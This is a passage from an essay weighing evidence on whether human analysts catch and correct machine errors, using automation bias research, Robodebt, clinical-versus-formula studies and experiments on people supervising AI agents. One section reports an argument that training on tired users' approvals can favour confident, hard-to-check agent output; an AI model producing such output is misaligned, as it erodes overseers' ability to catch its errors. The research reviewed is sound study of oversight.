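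Participants also answered 12 questions about what the images showed, and got 11.75 right on average. The paper does not break this figure down by setting, but with almost every answer correct, no setting could have done much better than another. The researchers saw no fabricated data in the recorded sessions, so participants had no such errors to catch. According to the paper's abstract, the interactive setting improved task completion, but all twelve participants completed the study. The results support the modest conclusion that people often prefer to let an agent work on its own when they think it can handle the task.

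*HiLSVA*'s worked examples are more useful for this premise than its user study. In one, the user wants to trace the air flow in a simulated tornado but doesn't know where the traces should start, so the system tries three starting regions and she picks the second after seeing the results. In another, a scan of a foot shows the toe bones only partly, and the user adjusts the picture by hand because describing the change in words would be cumbersome. In both cases the user could recognise a good result but could not have specified it beforehand. The user study left out the most open-ended example, an analysis of vortices behind a half-cylinder, because novices might not have understood it.

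People often discover what they are looking for only after seeing some results. But neither study shows how well agents do this exploratory work on their own, because *SciVisAgentBench* excluded open-ended tasks and *HiLSVA*'s participants worked on predefined tasks. According to *HiLSVA*, finding out whether workflows like the vortex analysis lead to discoveries would take long-term studies with domain scientists.

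### Does the analyst know things that are not in the data?

Martin knows what a forged certificate costs and what police found on Chris at the traffic stop, and neither fact is on the phone. *Epistemological role of human reasoning in data-informed decision-making* (2023) argues more generally that every model leaves out part of the world, so someone has to judge where the data came from and whether they suit the decision. It adds that the intuition experts use to fill the gaps can also bring in bias. The article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment.

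Tam, Kothari and Chen (2017), in *An Analysis of Machine- and Human-Analytics in Classification*, did make a direct comparison. They looked at decision trees, which sort items by asking a series of questions about measured features. An algorithm that builds a tree has to choose which feature to ask about and where to place the cut between one answer and the other. A common method is to choose the split that reduces the mixture of types the most:

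gain = H(D) − [w₁H(D₁) + w₂H(D₂)]

H is the entropy of a group, which measures how mixed it is, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of items that fall into the two new groups. An even mixture of four types has an entropy of 2 bits. If a split produces two groups that are each an even mixture of two types, each group has an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit.

The researchers collected 196 images from the internet, 49 each of bubble charts, treemaps, bar graphs and parallel coordinates plots, and computed 222 features for each image. Two established algorithms, C4.5 and CART, built decision trees from some of the images, and so did an image-processing researcher with eight months' experience of visual analytics. The image-processing researcher used a display with a vertical axis for each feature and a coloured line for each image. C4.5's scores determined the order of the axes. The researcher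 typically inspected 5 to 20 axes before choosing one, and almost always moved the cut that C4.5 proposed. The study therefore compares a machine working alone with a person working with the machine, which is the right comparison for the safety argument.

They tested each tree on images that were not used to build it. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with test sets of 60, 136 and 60 images.

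| Images used to build the tree | C4.5 | CART | Person with visual analytics | Person's lead over the better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the collection | 68.3% | 68.3% | 70.0% | 1 image in 60 |
| 30% of the collection | 62.5% | 66.2% | 69.1% | 4 images in 136 |
| 70%, with most of the bubble charts then removed | 61.7% | 51.7% | 71.7% | 6 images in 60 |

The person's tree scored higher each time, and its lead was largest when the data were misleading about how common bubble charts are. But a lead of one image is no evidence that the person's tree is better, and a lead of four is only weak evidence. The person's tree also scored slightly higher after the bubble charts were removed, which suggests that chance moves these scores by a point or two. One researcher built all three trees from the same pool of images, and may have become familiar with some of the images used in later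 tests. In an earlier study of facial expressions in 68 videos, by some of the same researchers, the tree built by a person also did better, but it too was the work of a single researcher.

It is also unclear how much of the lead came from knowledge outside the data. When Tam and colleagues reviewed the two researchers' decisions, they found that some drew on such knowledge, as when the builder of the facial expression tree chose mouth width and lip curvature to identify smiles. In other decisions, the researchers just used the data better, by comparing several statistics at once, thinking ahead to later splits, and avoiding features with extreme values. C4.5 and CART do none of this, but a better algorithm could. Tam and colleagues mention that later work used insights from the facial expression study to improve machine learning methods, so the knowledge could be used without keeping a person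 in an interactive loop.

The argument for a human advantage relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that processing data cannot add information about the world beyond what the data already contain, whereas an analyst can add some because she has other sources. This is a good reason to think that she can help, though the theorem does not guarantee that what she adds is true.

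Language models weaken the premise somewhat, because a model trained on a large part of the internet also contains information that isn't on the phone. That may well include the fact that criminals use code words for forged documents. It won't include what an informant told Martin last week, but he could type that in before the analysis starts. The case for interactive analysis is strongest for knowledge whose relevance he recognises only when he sees something on the screen. For example, he may have known the price of a forged certificate for months but had no reason to mention it until he saw that sum next to the word "stamps" in a chat.

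### Does the display make errors visible?

HyperMatrix's colours show what the model predicts and how strongly. This helps when the model makes a wrong prediction with low confidence, because the analyst can look for middling values and check them. But a model can also be wrong with high confidence, and then the colour is misleading. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that colour coding nudges the user by catching her eye before she consciously examines anything. If the strong connections catch her eye, she is less likely to look at the weak ones, where any missed offender will be. A cutoff hides the weak connections altogether.

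To see whether a prediction is wrong, the analyst usually has to read the messages behind it. Fischer, Arya and colleagues point out that software still struggles to detect irony and coded synonyms, and that an expert can check for them at the closest zoom level. They estimate that an ordinary screen can usefully show around 256,000 cells at the overview level, but only about four items at the level of the original text. The analyst can therefore find errors in principle, but she can check only a few items at a time and has to decide where to look.

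False alarms are easier to find than omissions. If the software flags "hospital", Martin can open the chat and read about a broken ankle, but an omission leaves him no flagged chat to open. HyperMatrix helps somewhat by placing people with similar interests next to each other. If six neighbouring rows show a connection to forged documents and the seventh has a gap in the same column, the model may have missed a connection. This works when the model has failed for one person but not for the others. If it has never learned that "stamps" means certificates, it will miss the code in everyone's messages, and the column will be evenly pale, so no gap will stand out.

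The preview has a similar limit, since it shows which predictions a correction would change but not which of the changed predictions are correct.

The test of the judges in *SciVisAgentBench* gives a rough idea of how hard it can be to evaluate a machine's output by eye. Twelve experts scored images that agents had made, using the correct image and a written list of what to check. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.72 after the researchers excluded two experts who differed from the rest. Some of the disagreement probably reflects legitimate differences about quality. But an analyst examining a seized phone is in a worse position, because she has no correct answer to compare with.

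To test this premise properly, researchers would plant known errors in a collection of messages and count how many of them analysts find with and without the display. The comparison of HyperMatrix with other visual tools did not do this. Until someone runs such a test, the safest claim is that a good display makes false alarms and isolated omissions easier to find, but does little to reveal mistakes the model makes throughout the collection.

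### When corrections do more good than harm

Whether the analyst improves the result depends on how often she is right to overrule the machine. In a task with two possible outcomes, such as "relevant" and "irrelevant", this is easy to calculate. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the analyst corrects, and w the share of its correct results that she wrongly overturns. Then

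joint error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first term is the machine's errors that survive, and the second is the new errors that the analyst adds.

If a machine gets 10% of 1,000 messages wrong (e = 0.10), it makes 100 errors and 900 correct decisions. The analyst corrects 60% of the errors (c = 0.6), which leaves 40. If she wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions (w = 0.03), she adds 27 errors, and the total is 67, or 6.7%, clearly better than the machine alone. If she overturns 8% of them (w = 0.08), she adds 72 errors, and the total is 112, or 11.2%, which is worse than the machine alone even though she still corrected most of its errors.

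An analyst who reviews a machine's results does more good than harm as long as w, the share of correct results she overturns, is less than ce/(1 − e), where e is the machine's error rate and c is the share of its errors she corrects. If the machine errs 10% of the time and she corrects 60% of its errors, the limit is 6.7%. The limit is low because she has nine times as many opportunities to spoil a correct result as to fix a wrong one. If the machine errs only 1% of the time and she still corrects 60% of its errors, the limit falls to about 0.6%. An argument for human involvement that was sound for a poor classifier can therefore fail for a better one, even if the analyst is just as skilled.

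In this formula, c is the share of all the machine's errors that the analyst corrects, including those she never sees in the total. If the display draws her attention to half of the errors and she corrects 80% of those, c is only 0.4. With sign-off, c is zero for the messages the machine missed. With active learning, both c and w have to include the ripple effect, because a single label can correct or spoil many results at once. The next two sections cover measured correction rates and the errors that analysts add.

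The formula also counts every error equally, although a false accusation and a missed offender harm different people to different degrees. Suppose the machine's 100 errors consist of 20 false alarms (harmless messages it flagged) and 80 omissions (relevant messages it missed). The analyst corrects 3 of the false alarms and 57 of the omissions, but she has become suspicious and reads criminal meaning into 27 harmless messages that the machine had rightly passed over. The total falls from 100 errors to 67, while the number of harmless messages in the case file rises from 20 to 44. The harm has fallen by about a third if both kinds of error are equally bad, but it has risen from 180 to 243 if a false alarm is five times as bad as an omission. Someone has to decide which weighting is right, because the error rate alone can't determine it.

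### What Robodebt shows about removing human checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed human checks from government decisions about welfare debts. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. Before the scheme, an officer who found a mismatch would usually investigate, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Under the scheme, an automated system told the recipient to explain the mismatch. If she didn't supply the details, the system spread her income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from that.

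The averaging gave wrong results for anyone with uneven earnings. A student might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Spread over the year, her $26,000 comes to $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having hidden income the whole time she was on benefits. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later agreed to repay more than A$700 million. In 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

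The share of this harm that came from removing the officers depends on what they would have done had they stayed. If the agency had kept them only to approve each calculation, they would have found the arithmetic correct and signed, because the mistake was in the rule. In the formula, c would have been close to zero. Officers had also averaged incomes in some cases before the scheme began. If instead they had kept the time and authority to obtain pay records, they would probably have caught a large share of the false debts.

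But they could not have done so as fast as the scheme, which raised the number of reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. Officers had previously had to investigate each case, which limited how many people the agency could pursue, whether or not anyone intended it as a safeguard. Removing that requirement probably explains most of the scale of the harm. It does not explain the unlawful rule or the decision to make recipients disprove their debts. Ministers and senior officials were responsible for those.

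Robodebt is therefore good evidence against removing investigation from a process that accuses people, but it is weaker evidence for visual analytics. The task was a fixed calculation, with nothing to explore and no model to retrain. A chart showing a casual worker apparently earning exactly the same amount every fortnight might have helped an officer spot the problem, but the officer would still have needed permission to cancel the debt.

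## Whether analysts notice and correct machine errors

The safety argument's fourth premise is that analysts notice the machine's errors and correct them. An analyst may miss an error, or notice it and still leave it in. Few researchers have tested this premise in visual analytics, so most of the evidence comes from related kinds of work, such as child protection, policing and spreadsheet use.

### Automation bias

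Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, or an error of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence. Martin would make an error of omission if he skipped Carlos's chat because the software had marked nothing in it. He would make an error of commission if he reported Sarah as an accomplice because the software had flagged the word "hospital", without reading on to the part about the broken ankle.

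People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a good algorithm after seeing it err, as Dietvorst and colleagues found in their forecasting research. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, suggest that the type of task indicates which mistake will be more common. Research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnosis in cockpits, hospitals and industrial plants, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied predictions of other people's behavior. Working out whether "stamps" means certificates is a kind of diagnosis, so automation bias is probably the bigger danger for a police analyst. Complex tasks and time pressure, both common in police work, may make it worse.

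In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem, which she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation, but still has to step in when the machine fails. If a classifier has screened every chat for two years, the analyst will have little recent experience of criminal slang when the classifier misses a new code word.

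### Child-abuse calls with the wrong score

The best evidence that people can compensate for a machine's mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-abuse hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores calls from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that a child will later be placed outside the home, or that someone will report the child again. If the placement score was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

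The county later discovered that the program had misread some records, for instance by returning zero where a family had a history with the welfare system, so some of the displayed scores were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the program was introduced.

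Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of those with understated scores for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. This seems to have been good judgment, because social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in this range. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, workers were about as likely to request an investigation as they were for correctly labeled high-risk calls.

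Workers corrected overstated scores less well. Except at the top of the scale, scores that were too high did not markedly change what workers did. At the top, workers sent 66% of all calls labelled as needing a supervisor's approval to close for investigation, and 57% of the calls labelled this way by mistake. Some investigations of mislabelled calls may still have been justified, because the score was only one of several things workers had to consider.

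All of this could have happened without anyone noticing that a score was wrong. A worker who pays some attention to what the caller says and to the county's records will request more investigations when these contain alarming facts, whatever the score. The workers still had the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both conditions helped, although a study of past decisions could not separate their effects. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones.

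Martin would be in a similar position if he could open any chat and had learned to read seized messages without software, but an officer who only approves a finished list would not be.

### Human checks that failed

Green (2021) is much more pessimistic in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some let officials override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the algorithm and also consider other information. Green argued that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies requires.

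Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to verify the machine's output. He also cites findings that explanations can make people trust an algorithm more when it is wrong, and that people who do overrule an algorithm often choose the wrong cases. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges frequently rejected algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Green mentions the Allegheny County result but gives more weight to the evidence against human oversight.

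Some of that evidence is hard to interpret because a judge may know something about a defendant that the algorithm leaves out, so departing from its advice is not always a mistake. Green defines oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. This definition fits signing off on an algorithm's output better than interactive analysis, in which the analyst can also change the model. But the analyst still has to decide whether to accept each change, and Green's evidence applies to those decisions.

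His police examples come closest to Martin's work. In London, officers using live facial recognition believed the computer's matches were correct three times as often as they really were. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, in the first known case of its kind in the United States. Officers evidently do not always examine the evidence properly, even when it is available to them.

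A later case shows that a second check can also fail. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. A facial recognition search had returned an old photograph of her, and the victim then picked her out of a photo line-up. The two identifications may not have been independent, because the software searches for people who resemble the person in the footage, and a witness may well choose the same face for the same reason. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

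Wrongful arrests show how much harm an error of commission can do, but not how common such errors are, because when an officer rightly discards a bad match, there is no arrest to report.

### Checking a finished analysis

A careful checker has more to work with in a data analysis than in a single score or face. In an early study of AI-produced analyses, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) asked 22 people at a large software company to check answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Participants could read the assistant's explanation and code, and explore tables and summary charts of the data at each stage.

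The errors were subtle. When asked how many items customers bought in November and later returned, the assistant counted units rather than distinct products. When asked for the top-rated Nivea products, it overlooked the brand "Nivea Men".

The researchers recorded 52 checks, of which 39 involved a faulty analysis. Participants started 41 of the checks by working out what the assistant had done. They noticed at least one possible problem in 34 of the 52. They often used the data to test their suspicions. Outside knowledge helped too, as when one participant saw *Jurassic World* in a list that was supposed to contain only Bollywood films.

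Another participant used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what answer to expect for the November question. That expectation contained the assistant's mistake, so the result matched it and the participant accepted a wrong answer. Participants were probably unusually alert in this study, because Gu and colleagues had first shown everyone a faulty example to put them on guard.

AI systems have improved greatly since then, but people still miss many of their errors in newer experiments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that carries out tasks on the web. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts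 ended with a wrong answer.

In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished answers using different summaries. They found the fewest errors when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. The third study tested a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In visual analytics, showing clearly how a machine reached a result may therefore make a wrong result more convincing.

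*EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which language models rate teaching videos. Researchers planted errors in the system's output and had experts review it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 55% of errors that were 4 points off, but only 29% of those that were 2 points off.

If these experts corrected every error they caught and wrongly changed every correct output they objected to, the joint-error formula implies that they would reduce total errors only if the machine was wrong more than about 19% of the time. In practice, the experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the machine's, which limits both the harm from bad outputs and the benefit from good ones.

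Reviewers cannot detect some problems from a single analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents opposing personas, and the agents reached diverging results from the same data. Each of 40 analyses then went to three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, who did not know that an AI had produced it. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers found no major methodological error. An analysis could be defensible even though other reasonable choices led to a different result. Likewise, a supervisor who receives one diagram of The Medics cannot tell that another sensible threshold would have left Eggert out.

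### Does steering catch more errors than reviewing?

An analyst who follows the work as it happens might catch a mistake before later steps hide it. To show that visual analytics has this advantage over final sign-off, an experiment would have to compare how many errors are missed by people who steer an analysis and by people who review a finished one. The closest experiment used spreadsheets rather than visual analytics.

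*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. The user sees the formula and the reason for it, and can ask questions, edit that step or try an alternative without losing the original. The comparison system was the same agent without these features. It made all its changes at once and summarized them, and the user could then ask for corrections. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with each system.

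Participants detected an average of 2.12 issues per session with PISTA, compared with 1.75 when they reviewed finished work. They met 53% of the task's requirements with PISTA and 50% without it. These differences are small, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test alongside them. PISTA also suggested possible problems, so the issue count does not measure only what people noticed themselves. Sessions could also contain different numbers of issues, so the count does not show what share people caught.

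Participants understood the work better with PISTA. When asked to explain what the agent had done, they made 4.38 relevant points on average, compared with 2.94 with the other system. Several said that PISTA had drawn their attention to errors they would otherwise have missed. The paper's abstract claims that later review would not have found these errors, but this claim is based on the participants' own accounts. One participant said they trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Such trust could lead users to miss later errors that they would otherwise have caught.

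Users can also steer the agent before it starts. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people built spreadsheets with and without first agreeing on a plan with the agent. They preferred having a plan and needed fewer refinements afterwards, but the researchers found no notable difference between the finished spreadsheets. Both experiments suggest that steering makes the work easier to follow or more pleasant, without showing that it makes the result much more accurate.

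A study of biologists comes closer to visual analytics, although it did not compare steering with reviewing. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists use Anthropic's Claude Science to analyse their own tissue images. In this work, software often draws a boundary around each cell. A biologist checks the boundaries by overlaying them on the original image to see whether they follow the visible cells.

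All ten scientists looked at images to check the agent's work, but eight had trouble following what it was doing. One decided to stop the agent because it kept running after returning the processed image, and there was no way to tell why. The agent produced 75 charts and pictures across the ten sessions, none of them interactive. Four scientists left it a total of 17 times to inspect their data in napari, an image viewer they already knew. One of them did not get a working view until 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

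Hugie and colleagues did not plant errors, so their study cannot show how many the scientists missed. It does show experts going to some trouble to see the original evidence. It also shows that an agent can weaken visual analytics without removing the analyst, by replacing a display she could explore with a static picture. A police analyst with no other viewer, or no time to open one, might settle for the picture.

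### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

All these experiments were short, and an analyst who checks well for an hour may not do so after a year. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that good supervision requires. An agent produces plans, messages and intermediate results faster than an analyst can assess them and keeps asking for approval, so the analyst gradually pays less attention to what she approves. Bainbridge's irony also applies, because the agent does the work that would have maintained her skills.

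They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train it accordingly. If tired users approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, training will favour that kind of output, which is even harder to check properly.

The cited evidence includes studies that link regular use of AI to weaker skills, less critical thinking and poorer vigilance. It also includes research on experienced programmers, some of whom assumed that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Another study measured people's brain activity as they wrote essays and found reduced connectivity in those who used a language model.

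This evidence makes the argument plausible but does not establish it. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and reduced brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone will spot a misread chat. A better test would follow the same analysts for months and measure what share of planted errors they catch. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly ask whether workers who joined the child-abuse hotline after the program arrived would correct it as well as those hired earlier.

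Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections:

- People will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise while it is still working. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Nobody has followed users for long enough to know whether that is right.
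- Better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but reply that a tired person may not study them and that explanations can create undue trust. The results that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues obtained with their clearer interface support this reply.
- Supervision will become unnecessary once developers have trained AI systems to do what people intend. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated this, and that training based on users' preferences inherits the weaknesses of the users who supply them.

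### Tests of possible remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to keep people alert and skilled through measures such as breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI and an end to targets that reward fast approval. They also want developers to build software that keeps people thinking, for example by asking them to record their own view before they see the machine's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

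Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea in 2021, along with other designs that make people think before accepting advice. According to Hugie and colleagues, the designs reduced over-reliance, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest. A police force that chooses software based on what officers like might therefore reject the designs that would help them most.

Deciding before seeing the machine's answer does not help much when the person and the machine make the same mistake. Hugie and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The experts gave more weight to wrong AI estimates when these agreed with their own initial errors. If Martin has already decided that "stamps" means postage, a low score from the classifier will reassure him.

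Martin also cannot form his own view of 40,000 messages before he looks at the scores. He could read a random sample of 100 from the 39,700 that scored below the threshold. This would probably reveal a code word that the classifier had missed in thousands of messages. But if the classifier had missed only 40 messages, the sample would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

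The details of a remedy also matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares several prompts meant to make people think harder about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Some of the plans and drafts contained planted errors. People missed these errors least often with a prompt called "Assumptions" and most often with one called "WhatIf". The difference was statistically significant but modest. A prompt may therefore do little good unless it directs attention to the right question.

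Planting errors is also a way to monitor how well people are checking, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an overseer a break or more training if she misses them. The results would give the share of errors she corrects, which the safety argument depends on and most studies do not provide. A police force should plant the errors in copies of old cases, because a false message in a live investigation could end up as evidence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

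Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm, show that the human oversight it proposes works, and obtain public approval. For a program like AutoCommAnalyzer, the police could give officers old cases with known errors and measure how many of the errors they correct in the time they would normally have. If the officers missed most of the serious errors, the force would know before buying it that they could not be relied on to catch the program's mistakes.

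## Errors that the analyst brings in

The fifth premise of the safety argument is that the analyst's corrections do more good than harm. An analyst who stays alert and checks everything can still make a result worse. The strongest evidence for this is much older than visual analytics.

### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the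 earliest comparison of its kind that they know of.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 such studies in a book in 1954. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in all of them. (The book credited one study to the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

In several of these studies, the experts had more information than the formula. In one from 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students. The formula used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors had both of these, plus a personality inventory, further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades significantly worse. This casts doubt on the safety argument's second premise, that the analyst knows relevant things that are not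 in the data, because the counsellors had much more information and still predicted no better than the formula.

Grove and Meehl summarised 136 studies that compared expert judgement with formulas in health and human behaviour. They counted a study as a tie unless the gap in accuracy was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the expert. The eight had nothing obvious in common. Professional training and experience made little or no difference, and in most of the studies the experts again had more information than the formula used. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a separate review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners,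 also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

These results may mean that people are better at gathering facts than at combining them. If so, an analyst should enter what she knows and let the machine work out the consequences. HyperMatrix partly divides the work this way, since Martin can enter what he believes about Carlos but the model computes the final value.

### People working with machines

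Meehl compared an expert alone with a formula alone, but the safety argument requires comparing a machine alone with a machine and a person together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A g of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation.

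| What the person and AI together were compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
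| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The safety argument requires only that the combination do better than the AI alone. It did so comfortably when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by more than the average shortfall suggests.

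Two of the experiments illustrate the difference. They had the same design, and both used an AI system that was right 73% of the time. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was four percentage points worse than the AI alone. In the second, people classified pictures of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

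For every 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone made 27 mistakes and people working with the AI made 31. If, for illustration, people corrected 9 of the AI's mistakes, they must also have changed 13 right answers to wrong ones. For every 100 birds, the AI alone again made 27 mistakes, but people working with it made only 10, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain both results.

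Explaining the AI's answers or displaying its confidence in them made no significant difference. This casts doubt on tools like HyperMatrix, which rely on colour to show confidence. A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offers a possible reason. Most of the experiments gave participants no chance to learn how reliable the AI was. When participants received both explanations and feedback about the correct outcome, the human and AI together tended to outperform whichever of the two was better alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse. The studies also differed in other ways, so this result needs testing in new experiments before anyone builds on it. Even if it holds, it would not help Martin much, because he may learn from a trial whether the men he reported were guilty, but nobody will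 tell him about the messages he missed.

Evidence from particular professions is also discouraging. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists did not perform better on average when they received an AI system's predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier studies of face matching, a task closer to police work, in which people with AI help were never more accurate than the AI alone.

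Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, which suggested that the problem might be fading. But their automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), still finds a loss when human-AI combinations are compared with the better of the human or the AI alone. The average across 171 effect sizes is −0.35, with a confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the loss has not clearly grown. Better AI could well prolong the loss, since each improvement moves more tasks into the group where the AI is better alone and human involvement has tended to hurt performance.

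### Prediction and discovery

Defenders of visual analytics can fairly reply that almost all of this evidence concerns defined questions with a known answer, such as whether an offender will break parole or whether a review is fake. About 85% of the effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues collected came from tasks in which people chose between set options. They also had to leave out tasks that a person and an AI can do together but neither can do alone. Advocates would say that searching 40,000 messages for an unknown code is such a task.

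Grove and Meehl make a similar distinction. They say the dispute is about how to use a given set of facts to make a prediction about an individual, such as a criminal offender. It is not about the "phase of discovery", in which they accept that psychologists get their ideas from both statistics and experience.

Martin's work involves both discovery and judgment. When he realises that "stamps" might mean certificates, he is making a discovery, and the 136 studies don't apply. When he decides how likely it is that Carlos belongs to The Medics, given the messages, the surname and the shared flat, he is combining known facts into a judgment about an individual, a task experts have done badly at since 1928. He may switch between the two within a minute without noticing. A cautious force would leave him free to make discoveries but be much more suspicious when he overruled the machine's judgment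 about an individual, provided the machine had a good record on that kind of judgment.

The reply removes evidence against the analyst but provides none in her favour. If exploratory work has no known answer, nobody can count the errors she corrects or the ones she adds.

### Patterns in noise

Free exploration brings an error of its own. Suppose an analyst wonders which of Chris's contacts help with deliveries. For each of 20 contacts, she checks whether they write to him more often on delivery days. None of them is involved, but message traffic fluctuates, and each check has a 5% chance of showing a convincing pattern by accident. If the checks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false pattern is

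1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. With 100 checks it is over 99%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The false pattern is dangerous because it looks just like a real one, and because the analyst may report the one contact who stood out and forget the 19 who did not.

An analyst who runs 20 checks to find accomplices can reduce the risk of accepting a false pattern by demanding stronger evidence from each check. If she accepts only patterns that would appear by chance no more than 0.25% of the time, the probability of at least one false pattern across the 20 checks falls to about 5%, but she will also miss more of the real accomplices.

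In visual analytics, it is hard even to count the comparisons an analyst makes. Each glance at a chart is one, and she probably couldn't say afterwards how many charts she looked at. In *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, Pu and Kay (2018) treat this as part of a wider problem, in which an analyst who chooses her next step after seeing the data has many routes to something that looks interesting. They cite the statistician John Tukey, who championed exploration but warned that treating exploratory findings as confirmed is "destructively foolish".

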